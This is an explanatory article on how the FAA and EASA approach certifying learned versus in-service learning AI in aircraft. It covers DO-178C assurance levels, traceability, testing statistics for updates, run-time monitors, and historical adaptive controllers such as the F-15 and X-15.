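# Learned and learning AI: the FAA's distinction in aviation safety assurance

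## How aircraft software is approved and what the FAA distinguishes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. It must approve an airliner's design, including the software behind its displays, autopilot and engines, before the airliner may carry passengers. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* divides AI for aircraft into two kinds. Learned AI finishes its training before it enters service and then stays the same until its developer releases a new version. Learning AI keeps changing while it is in use. The distinction matters because, for any software, the developer gathers evidence about one fixed program, and the FAA's approval covers that program.

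### From a rule to a stack of evidence

The regulations contain little about code. They require that a system on an airplane or helicopter perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard. Regulators call such rules performance-based because they set the result and let the manufacturer choose the method.

The manufacturer first carries out a safety assessment, in which engineers list what every system does, ask how each function could fail, and grade the consequences. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an invented example of an aircraft that lands by camera. A wrong pitch angle could destroy the aircraft, so it ranks as catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect the runway ranks as major, with a limit of once in ten thousand approaches.

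That grade sets the software's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A for the worst consequences to E for none. The level depends on the setting as well as the function. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for small drones, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

Next comes DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has no legal force of its own. The FAA accepts it as a means of compliance, a recognized way to show that software meets the regulations. The standard consists largely of objectives, such as showing that the source code matches its requirements, and the DAL determines how many of them apply. Rapita Systems, in its *DO-178C Guidance*, gives these counts:

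| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author must check the work. The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives require independence.

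### One requirement, followed through

A hypothetical requirement states that the system shall turn on a warning when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the landing gear is not locked down. In this example, the safety assessment puts the function at level C.

Engineers break the requirement into smaller ones that a programmer can code directly: read the height from the radio altimeter, reject readings marked invalid, compare the rest with 500, check the gear switch, and set the warning. Each has an identifier and a link to the original requirement. The programmer then writes the code, built around a single "if" statement, and a reviewer checks it against the requirements. Testers also write their cases from the requirements. They try 499 feet with the gear up, 501 feet, 300 feet with the gear locked, and then an invalid reading.

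The result is traceability. As Durand and colleagues describe it, each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. The links also run backward, so they can be used to find both missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests themselves. It measures how much of the code they exercised, and DO-178C sets a stricter measure at each step up from level C:

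- At level C, the tests must run every statement. For the gear warning, one test can do that: low, with the gear up.
- At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, which adds a test where the warning stays off.
- At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests here: low with the gear up (warning on), high with the gear up (off), and low with the gear locked (off). The first and second differ only in height, the first and third only in the gear.

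The measure reveals code that ordinary testing misses. For example, a programmer might leave in a few lines that mute the warning during maintenance. No requirement covers those lines, so no requirement-based test reaches them, and the coverage report lists them as code that never ran. The developer must then add the missing requirement or test, or remove the lines.

Configuration control comes last. Every requirement, source file, test and result gets a version number, and the finished program gets a part number. These records let an engineer rebuild exactly the same program and show that the test results came from it.

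Now suppose the manufacturer wants the warning at 600 feet. The edit changes one digit, but the existing test results are for the previous version of the program. Under DO-178C, the developer has to carry out a change impact analysis to find everything the edit could affect, including any other function that uses the same constant. This means going back to the safety assessment, following the traceability links, and examining how data, control and timing run through the program. The developer then verifies the affected parts again and releases the software under a new identifier. The developer can reuse earlier evidence only where someone has shown that the change leaves it valid.

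There is no step in this for a program that changes the 500 to 600 by itself, in flight.

### Software that does not hold still

Long before the roadmap, three Honeywell engineers writing for NASA pointed out that DO-178C's requirement-based tests assume non-adaptive software (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013, *Final Report - Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*).

A later, fuller report for the FAA, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behavior through active feedback, in pursuit of a goal, as its environment changes. A controller that looks up its settings in a table by airspeed and temperature does not qualify, because engineers filled in the table beforehand. An adaptive controller measures its performance and adjusts its own parameters. It can therefore cope with conditions its designers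 did not foresee, but it can also tune itself to noise.

The report then separates adaptive systems by when they adapt. Some adapt only during design, after which engineers can freeze the result and remove the feedback. Others keep adapting in operation, either continuously or from time to time. The FAA drew almost the same distinction eight years later. The roadmap's footnotes do not cite the report, so its influence on the FAA's distinction is an inference, though Durand and colleagues credit the 2016 report with drawing the boundary between adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

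Wilkinson and colleagues also went through the DO-178C objectives one by one for an example controller. They concluded that one could work out how the standard applies to a particular adaptive system, but not readily how it applies to adaptive systems in general. A notice at the front of their research report states that it is not FAA policy.

*The Benefit of AI/ML*, a 2021 industry slide deck on the FAA's website, describes two products. One meets the performance standard from the start and improves with use. The other starts below the standard, but trials show that it learns quickly and soon exceeds it. This raises the question of whether the FAA could make an accommodation for the second product.

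A company could reasonably want this, but it fits badly with the gear-warning example, because the developer would be asking for approval of a program that fails its tests, based on a forecast about a later program that does not exist yet. The slides include the questions of how many representative environments the product would have to show improvement in, and whether a built-in monitor that alerts the operator when performance drops would be enough protection.

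The product that starts above the standard has a milder form of the same problem. Once it learns something, it is no longer the version that was tested, and the original test results cannot show that the change was an improvement.

Another question in the deck concerns learning that happens "in the cloud," with updated databases sent to the aircraft. The answer depends on whether each database undergoes safety assurance before it reaches the aircraft, which the slides don't specify.

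### The roadmap and its standing

In 2022, the FAA's Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee pushed for an official position on AI. *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) reproduces a follow-up request from the committee's aircraft safety subcommittee. The subcommittee wrote that companies were reluctant to put AI into new products because they did not know how certification would work. Among other things, it asked for procedures for updating models inside systems that the FAA had already certified. It called other regulators' roadmaps "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry."

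According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) by Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, the FAA began writing the roadmap in May 2023 and held two rounds of discussion with industry before the final draft of June 2024. David Boulter, the FAA's head of aviation safety, signed it on July 23, 2024. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the FAA released it quietly at a specialists' meeting the next day, while Pham dates the official release to August.

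The roadmap sets out seven principles. They include using existing aviation rules wherever they work, starting with lower-risk applications, and treating AI as a computer rather than a person. The fourth principle is to distinguish learned AI from learning AI.

It is a strategy, not a rule, so an aircraft still has to meet the same regulations as before. For a particular AI project, the FAA agrees on the criteria with the company in an issue paper, a document that records how the project will deal with a novel certification question. The agency expects the existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but thinks learning AI may need new ones.

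The document is labeled "Version I," and the FAA promised periodic updates, but no second version seems to have appeared. Pham (2025) was still presenting the same principles in May 2025 in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject as of September 28, 2026, though a finished policy could exist elsewhere. The standards question also remains open, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

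### Who changes the algorithm

The FAA defines learned AI implementations as those that are "static in the operating environment." Developers train them and put the specific trained version through safety assurance before anyone uses it. Learning AI implementations are "dynamic in the operating environment." The learning mechanism is part of the installed system, so it is "not possible to qualify each version," and the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA has postponed that work as a lower priority.

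The definitions are based on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in the environment where it operates. According to a footnote, this is what matters for safety, regardless of how the AI was created. Two neural networks with the same structure and training data can therefore fall into different categories if one keeps updating its weights after installation.

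Many engineers would call learned AI "offline learning" and learning AI "online learning". The FAA avoids those words because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet, which is a separate matter. An aircraft that downloads a new, already assured version every month has learned AI, while an engine controller that retunes itself in flight has learning AI even if it has no network connection.

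### What "frozen" does not mean

The definition of "learned" AI does not require a system to be deterministic, though the FAA has encouraged that reading a little. The roadmap introduces the distinction as one between "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and algorithms that continue to change, and Pham tells his audience that learned AI "creates deterministic algorithms." A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Many frozen systems are deterministic, but freezing a program does not make it so. A language model with fixed weights that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question.

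Ordinary software can also vary in its output. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a program that runs several threads at once. The threads may reach shared data in a different order each time, which sometimes changes the output. Conversely, an adaptive system with no randomness in its update rule will always develop the same way from the same starting point and experience, but an engineer has to know that experience to predict what the system will do. Wilkinson and colleagues found "deterministic" so hard to pin down that they dropped it for most of their report and asked instead how well engineers can understand, predict and verify the effects of adaptation. Durand and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic models and, as a separate step, exclude models that learn in service.

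A frozen system is not necessarily explainable. A neural network can have thousands of fixed weights that no engineer can trace to a requirement, and this lack of traceability is the main obstacle to approving learned AI under DO-178C.

A frozen model can still be unsafe. If it has a blind spot, that blind spot is present on every aircraft that carries the model. The model can also become less suitable without changing, if the aircraft starts flying in conditions the developer never considered. Freezing does ensure that the program on the aircraft is the same one the developer tested, so the test results still apply to it.

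## Approving a learned system and each of its updates

Suppose the maker of the landing-gear warning replaces the gear switch with a camera and a neural network that detects whether the wheels are down. The top-level requirement stays the same, but engineers can no longer break it into requirements small enough to code, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a lowered wheel. Instead, developers collect thousands of labeled pictures. Training software then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, until the outputs mostly match the labels.

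A trained network breaks the chain of traceability. According to the FAA, its lower-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, which may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic. An auditor cannot trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to particular weights, so tracing no longer exposes missing or unwanted functions.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. In the original gear warning, the coverage report would have revealed a few leftover lines of code that muted the alarm. A network that mistakes snow-covered wheels for a missing wheel has no such lines, because the error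 comes from the same weights that give the right answer on a clear day.

### A function first, then a program

The FAA splits the job into two steps. Engineers first assess the trained model as "just a mathematical function" that turns inputs into outputs. They then assure the software and hardware that carry out the function, which the agency calls "entirely traditional" work. In the second step, the list of weights serves as the specification to which a programmer can trace code, so conventional verification can catch a wrongly copied weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that small differences between the powerful computers used to train a model and the limited avionics hardware that runs it can change its output.

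Pham divides responsibility in a similar way. The makers of the training software answer for the learning process, the model's developers for its behavior, and the implementers for the software installed on the aircraft. The company applying for approval answers for the safety of the whole aircraft.

For the first step, the FAA has described six model characteristics in meetings with industry. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples illustrate them with a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centerline.

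| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modeling data | Average gap between estimated and labeled distance |
| Behavior | Outputs both inside and outside the specified operating conditions | Output when the camera sees a taxiway instead |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error when the model makes predictions | Typical error on a new landing |
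| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence that the error stays below one meter |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Effect of a smudge on the lens |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Enough wet runways and low sun |

Applicants must turn these into requirements for their own system and show that the deployed system meets them. This restores some traceability, but it links each requirement to a measured property of the whole function rather than to particular weights.

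The FAA and NASA are also exploring a broader framework called the Overarching Properties, in which the developer argues that a product has three properties and supports each with evidence:

- **Intent:** the specified behavior is what the users actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its specification requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

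The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In conventional code, an engineer can identify and examine the unrequired part, such as the leftover mute function, but engineers have no comparable way to separate the required parts of a network from the rest.

### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has taken a compact neural network through the FAA's issue-paper process. The network runs the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose this function because it is low risk. It only gives advice, so it ranks at DAL D.

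Bezzecchi and colleagues (Cofer works at Collins) report that the company began with a white paper on the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the network is specified to work. The white paper also described where the training data came from, how engineers prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training. It included test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's criteria.

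The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several FAA equipment standards. Although the network was a small component of a larger system, the FAA did not treat it more leniently. A Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) said the work with the FAA took more than a year and was meant to test the certification path, not to add a new capability.

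The case shows that the existing process can accommodate a neural network, but it doesn't show much about harder cases. DO-178C's structural coverage measures apply only at level C and above, so Collins did not have to replace them. The older algorithm could also supply a correct answer for any test the engineers chose, whereas a camera network depends on people or other instruments to label each picture. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion but may have no time to correct a bad steering command just after touchdown.

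*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that conventional assurance can accommodate machine learning up to level C for some uses, including a network that classifies runway signs. It concludes that standard verification is not enough above that level. In 2024, the FAA thought internationally harmonized methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

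### A runway system at level A

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study from July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues examine what the highest level would require. They invented a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centerline after landing. Three cameras each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering corrections to the autopilot.

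The system has not been built, but the team examined real networks that other researchers had trained on flight simulator images. Four networks learned from one lighting condition each, and a fifth learned from all four. The table gives their errors on test images (lower is better). The score combines errors in position and heading, so it cannot be converted directly to meters.

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
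|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Of the networks compared, the one trained on everything had the lowest error at night, but that error was still four to six times its error in the other conditions.

The study's main result concerns innocuity. A network will sometimes receive an ordinary image unlike any in its training data and give a wrong answer. No check inside the network can detect the mistake, because the network has no other information to compare its answer against. Paul and colleagues therefore put part of the protection outside the network. They used three units and required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

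This only helps if the units make different mistakes. Three copies of the same network could all misread a dark runway and agree on the wrong position. The study offers the requirement as an example and does not assess it.

The study also leaves open how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for conventional sensors. This is a serious gap at level A, where the limit is one in a billion. The study sets out the structure of a safety argument, but the evidence to support it is still missing. The other FAA research report of 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, also calls for better methods of managing the uncertainty in AI models.

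Engineers can avoid the statistical problem in one situation, when a table already lists the correct outputs. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified collision-avoidance systems whose correct advice is stored in a huge table. They trained networks to reproduce the table, checked them at every entry, and saved each network's mistakes in a small table of exceptions. The networks got at least 97% of entries right, and the exceptions corrected the rest. The combined system is therefore right at every listed point, although real aircraft also fly between the points. A camera system can't use this method because no table lists every possible runway image.

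### A standard that is still a draft

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Its draft standard is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers. It will apply only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B.

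The draft adds a stage between system design and the software standards. Developers write requirements for the model and its data processing, manage the training data, train the model and verify it. They then implement the model under DO-178C, or the equivalent hardware standard, and check that the installed version performs like the trained one.

Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with roughly 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

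The FAA takes part in this work but objects that the draft emphasizes the development process over the artifact installed on the aircraft. A careful team can follow every step and still produce a network that fails at night. But tests can miss a weakness that a review of the training data would reveal, such as a shortage of night images. The dispute also affects how much work each update takes, because a company could reuse much of its evidence about the training process but has to repeat measurements of the artifact whenever it changes.

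The FAA's own guidance is late too. The roadmap scheduled two drafts for the last quarter of 2024: a policy statement telling companies to disclose early any use of AI, and a memo listing points to settle in an issue paper. Position papers on specific uses were due in early 2026. The FAA doesn't seem to have published any of these, though it keeps finished policies in a separate database. The roadmap set no date for advisory circulars, which would give all companies a common method.

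### From service data to a new version

Suppose an approved runway network performs poorly at night. Under the FAA's roadmap, the developer may record data in service, use them to train the network further, and release an updated version. The updated network is still learned AI because the training happens off the aircraft.

The new version must go through safety assurance before release. After release, the developer monitors it under the aircraft's continued operational safety program, the FAA's system for finding and correcting problems in service. Monitoring can also show that operating conditions have moved outside the range considered at approval. The FAA sees frequent updates as an opportunity, since service data help developers find faults quickly, but notes that having to assure each version limits how often a developer can release one.

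The two-step strategy suggests which evidence a developer might reuse after an update. If only the weights change, the code that multiplies and adds them stays the same, so much of the evidence for that code may still apply after a change impact analysis. The developer would still have to check that the new weights were installed correctly. Evidence about the model's behavior is harder to reuse.

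An engineer who changes a number in conventional code from 500 to 600 can look up every function that uses it. A typical neural network processes every input with largely the same weights, so retraining it on night images can also change its answers for images taken at noon. Suppose a very simple model estimates position by multiplying one measurement by a single weight of 2.0, and retraining raises the weight to 2.1 to correct an error at night. Every daytime estimate then rises by 5% as well. In a real network, changes to many weights can partly offset one another, so some answers may barely change, but the developer has to test the network to find out which.

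The runway networks suggest that the side effects can be large. The network trained only on overcast images had an error of 1.2 on overcast tests and 78.5 at night. The network trained on all conditions had a night error of only 15.7, but its overcast error was 2.7, more than twice the first network's. The two were trained separately and are not successive versions of one network, but a developer who broadened the training data could face the same trade-off.

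Developers can try to confine a change by leaving the old network untouched and adding a second one for night landings. The daytime evidence still applies if the switch between the two networks works. Developers therefore have to assure the switch as well, and dusk becomes an important test condition.

### How many tests an update needs

The following calculation illustrates what testing can show about a network's failure rate, but it is not an FAA requirement. Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of landings. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the network passes all *n* tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

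To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4,700. A company that releases twelve versions a year needs about 36,000 failure-free tests a year if no evidence carries over from one version to the next. If the limit is one failure in ten thousand, it needs about 360,000 a year. For a limit of one in a billion, a single version would need about three billion tests, so testing alone cannot support approval at the highest level.

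The tests also have to represent real operations and be independent of one another. Images taken one second apart on the same landing look very similar, so 3,000 of them provide far less evidence than images from 3,000 separate landings.

The confidence applies to each version separately. If all twelve versions had a true failure rate of exactly 0.1%, each would still have a 5% chance of passing its 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passed during the year would be about 46%.

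Using the same 3,000 tests for every version would save money, but the tests become less reliable once developers learn from the results. Suppose a version fails 30 of the tests, a rate of 1%. The team adds those 30 cases to the training data, and the next version passes every test. The old tests cannot show whether the new version improved in general or only on those 30 cases, in which case it could still fail on nearly 1% of new landings.

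A team that trains many candidates and keeps the one that passes has this problem even if it never looks at the individual failures, because some candidates will pass by luck. Paul and colleagues therefore require developers to keep final qualification data logically separate from development data. They note that sharing would do no harm if the qualification data covered the operating conditions completely, but a camera system's test images can only be a sample. The developer can still use the old tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work, but needs new tests to support a new 3/*n* claim.

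Companies would like a less expensive way to get updates approved. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation said at the panel Evans covered that he could imagine periodic updates without full recertification, but that regulators and industry would first have to define a mechanism for them. "Updating safely is the next big question," he said. The FAA's roadmap calls for assurance methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, but does not specify how much evidence a small revision would need.

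## Approving a system that learns in service

Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft with the runway network on board, and each network now retrains itself after every flight. If each aircraft makes five flights a day, the fleet produces 1,000 new versions daily.

All 200 networks start out identical. By the first evening, one has learned from a snowy runway and another from a desert one, and they continue to diverge. Each version needs 3,000 failure-free tests to support a 0.1% limit on its failure rate, so this airline would need three million tests a day for its 1,000 new versions. Each version flies once and is then replaced, so none builds up a service record. If a network misjudges a landing, investigators have to recover the version that made the mistake, and they can't assume that the other 199 aircraft share the fault or are free of it.

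The FAA defines learning AI by whether the learning happens inside the installed system and does not mention speed, so a network that retrained itself once a year, with nobody releasing the result, would still count. Under the FAA's roadmap, safety assurance for such a system must be built into either the environment where it operates or the learning process. The roadmap warns that the system could otherwise adapt in ways that make it worse, or learn something that is inaccurate or does not generalize.

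### Proving something about the learning

Engineers can prove in advance where very simple learning will lead. Suppose the network stays frozen and the system learns only one number, a correction for a camera that has slipped on its mount. After each landing, a second instrument measures the remaining error, and the system removes a tenth of it. After *n* landings, 0.9ⁿ of the original error is left, so 22 landings remove about 90% of it. The proof covers every version of the system that this rule can produce, so engineers don't have to test each one.

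But the proof assumes that the second instrument is right. If it reads half a meter too far left, the system will learn the same error just as dependably.

Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network that retrains on whatever data it encounters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance," but this doesn't supply what the FAA is missing, because it covers training that has already ended. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines the term as the planned work that justifies confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the training takes place offline and produces a static model under configuration control.

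Even there, the methods for meeting one of EASA's objectives are immature. That objective calls for generalization bounds, numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. EASA considers the methods especially immature when the training data have no labels, and will at first accept models trained on such data only at level D. An aircraft that learns on its own would often have only unlabeled data, since nobody is on board to label the pictures.

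### Limits and tests on board

A developer could instead limit what the learning can change. If the camera correction can only move between −1 and +1 meter in steps of 0.1, it has 21 possible settings, and engineers can test them all before approval. Ten such corrections have about 17 trillion combinations, and a network with thousands of adjustable weights has far too many to test this way.

Capping the effect on the output is more practical. For example, the network may shift the steering command by no more than two degrees, whatever it learns, and engineers show that the aircraft can tolerate that. But a smaller correction that swings left and right at the wrong rhythm can do more harm than a steady one at the limit. A tight cap also blocks useful adaptation, especially after damage, when the aircraft may need a large correction.

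Another option is to test new versions automatically on board. The aircraft trains a candidate version in the background, runs it through stored test landings, and switches to it only if it passes. This approach copies the release process for learned AI but leaves out the people, so the test program has to be trustworthy enough to replace them. This approach also has some statistical problems.

Suppose 1% of the fleet's candidates, or ten a day, have a true failure rate of 0.1%, which is too high. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so the fleet would accept a bad version every two days on average, even with fresh tests each time. Stored tests are worse because they cover the conditions the developer already knew about, and the system learns in service to handle the others.

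The comparison also needs a fixed reference. If each update may increase the error by up to 1% over the previous version, the error can double after 70 updates, or two weeks at five flights a day with one update per flight. Comparing every candidate with the version the FAA originally approved prevents this.

### A monitor and a backup

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system's output during operation and hands control to a simpler backup when the output crosses a limit. This does not involve showing that each new version is good. On the runway, the monitor might predict where a steering command will take the aircraft and switch to conventional radio guidance if the aircraft would end up too far from the centerline. The monitor and the backup never change, so developers can assure them by ordinary methods while the network keeps learning.

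The FAA lists three questions that research has to answer about this arrangement:

- Did the designers build the monitor's evaluation model correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why isn't it the primary system?
- How much confidence is there that the backup really can guarantee it?

The roadmap raises these questions about learned AI, but they apply at least as much to learning AI. The second question often has a reasonable answer, which is that a backup can be safe without being very useful, for example if it can only break off the landing and climb away. That answer fails when the aircraft is damaged. If part of the tail has jammed, the simple conventional controller may no longer work, and the adaptive system may be the only one that can fly the aircraft. Run-time assurance is therefore weakest when learning in flight has the most to offer.

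The network and its monitor, like the three runway units, must not be prone to the same errors, so the monitor needs its own sensors. Even then, the monitor catches only errors that cross a limit, so a learned error that stays just inside the limit can persist for months.

Learning can also undermine the evidence for the backup. Suppose the network needs the backup once in 100,000 landings, and the backup fails once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a billion landings. If the network gets worse and needs the backup once in 1,000 landings, the joint failure rate rises a hundredfold, to one in ten million, even though the backup hasn't changed. The developer would therefore have to track how often the backup takes over and stop the learning if it starts taking over more often.

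### Watching the fleet and certifying it again

The FAA says that learning AI may need new rules, such as active monitoring of performance and recurrent certification. It does not describe how either would work.

Monitoring is already part of the plan for learned AI. EASA (2026) also advised aviation regulators from Asia and the Pacific to ask how a company will detect degraded performance and data drift after deployment. With a frozen network, every flight by every aircraft adds to the evidence about one program. In the learning fleet, one aircraft's network can get worse with little change in the fleet's average. If one network's failure rate rises to 1%, that aircraft will have about one failure every 20 days, but the fleet's overall rate will rise by only 0.005 percentage points.

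Recurrent certification would re-examine the system at intervals, much as airlines regularly check their pilots. An annual examination would catch slow decline. But each aircraft would go through about 1,825 versions between examinations, and the version that passed would be replaced after the next flight. The airline could keep the approved version by turning learning off until the next examination, but the system would then be learned AI with annual updates.

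The most credible design would combine several of these measures: a cap on the learned correction, a monitor with its own sensors, and a rule that returns the aircraft to the approved version when the backup takes over too often. Such a system could learn only small corrections, but these may be enough to compensate for a camera that has slipped out of position.

### Two aircraft that adapted in flight

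Research aircraft flew with adaptive controls long before the roadmap. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a modified F-15 fighter to test both learned and learning networks. In 1999, the aircraft flew with networks that engineers had trained on the ground with wind-tunnel data. These networks estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. Their weights stayed fixed in flight, so they were learned AI in the FAA's later terms.

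The next step was a network that learned corrections to those estimates in flight. At first, NASA did not connect it to the controls. Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2004 that, in simulation, the learned corrections improved the aircraft's handling in pitch (nose-up and nose-down motion).

A second-generation system did act on the controls. The network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual motion and the motion the pilot had asked for. To test the system, NASA simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving surfaces of the horizontal tail. When one is stuck, a pilot who tries to raise the nose also rolls the aircraft. With the learning on and with it off, pilots flew in formation with another aircraft.

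In 2007, John Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported mixed results from testing the network on the kind of failure it was meant to handle. Learning generally improved the pitch response, but it also contributed to a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other.

The X-15 accident involved a much simpler system. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it moved the controls in response to an error. The gain has to be high in very thin air, where the controls have little effect, but the same gain would shake the aircraft lower down. The MH-96 kept raising the gain until it sensed a slight oscillation, then lowered it. The controller had worked on dozens of flights.

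On November 15, 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. Near the top of the flight, at 266,000 feet, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and it then went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, diving upside down but high enough to recover. By then, the MH-96 had fallen into an oscillation that kept it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

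The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. The adaptive controller did not start the accident, but it deprived the pilot of a good chance of surviving. In 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky re-examined the flight in simulation. A modern adaptive controller, with an update rule derived from a stability proof, coped with conditions in which a model of the MH-96 failed. This supports assuring the learning rule itself, at least for systems simple enough to have such a proof.

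Neither aircraft's control system is close to modern machine learning. The MH-96 had no neural network or training data, and it resembles learning AI only in that it adjusted a few of its own gains from feedback. The F-15 is a better match because it adjusted network weights in flight, but the network was small and corrected a conventional controller that engineers understood well. A large vision network that retrains itself can fail in many more ways. NASA also flew the F-15 as a research aircraft under the agency's own safety review, so the project did not have to show how a manufacturer could satisfy the FAA.

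### No route to approval yet

The FAA made learning AI a lower priority in 2024, saying that more research was needed before focused work could begin. It expected the subject to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. No research project in the roadmap's schedule is specifically about learning AI. One project, due at the end of 2025, was to evaluate whether a digital twin (a computer model that runs alongside the real system) could monitor AI during operation, which could help with both learned and learning systems.

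Companies asked in 2021 about credit for products that improve with use. In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the industry's trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, agrees with the FAA that learning AI, unlike learned AI, will need new regulatory approaches.

EASA, the European regulator, has been more explicit than the FAA. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, mainly covers supervised learning, with some objectives for unsupervised learning, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only systems trained offline. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this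 stage. EASA expects developers to train offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process. This is close to how the FAA treats learned AI, but the FAA has postponed the question of learning AI, while EASA proposes to rule it out for now.

EASA's proposal is not yet law. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The article also says EASA expected to add reinforcement learning and generative models later.

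Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A developer can run all the trials in a simulator and freeze the result before installation, which makes it learned AI, so covering reinforcement learning does not imply permission to learn in service. The announcement by EASA (2026) also mentions advanced automation, including operations with no human present, but not learning in service. Advanced automation does not require such learning, because a system can have a great deal of authority over an aircraft without changing its own weights.

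### Whether offline retraining is enough

The case for learning in service is that an aircraft needs to adapt to new conditions, wear and damage. These differ mainly in how quickly it has to adapt.

A network may learn more about new conditions from offline retraining than from learning in service. Suppose airports introduce a new type of runway light that appears on 2% of landings. A single aircraft encounters it once every ten days, but a fleet of 200 encounters it 20 times a day. After a month, the developer has about 600 examples, while an aircraft learning alone would have three. The developer also has time to check the labels. The network has a known weakness during that month, but the airline can limit the risk by not using it at airports with the new lights.

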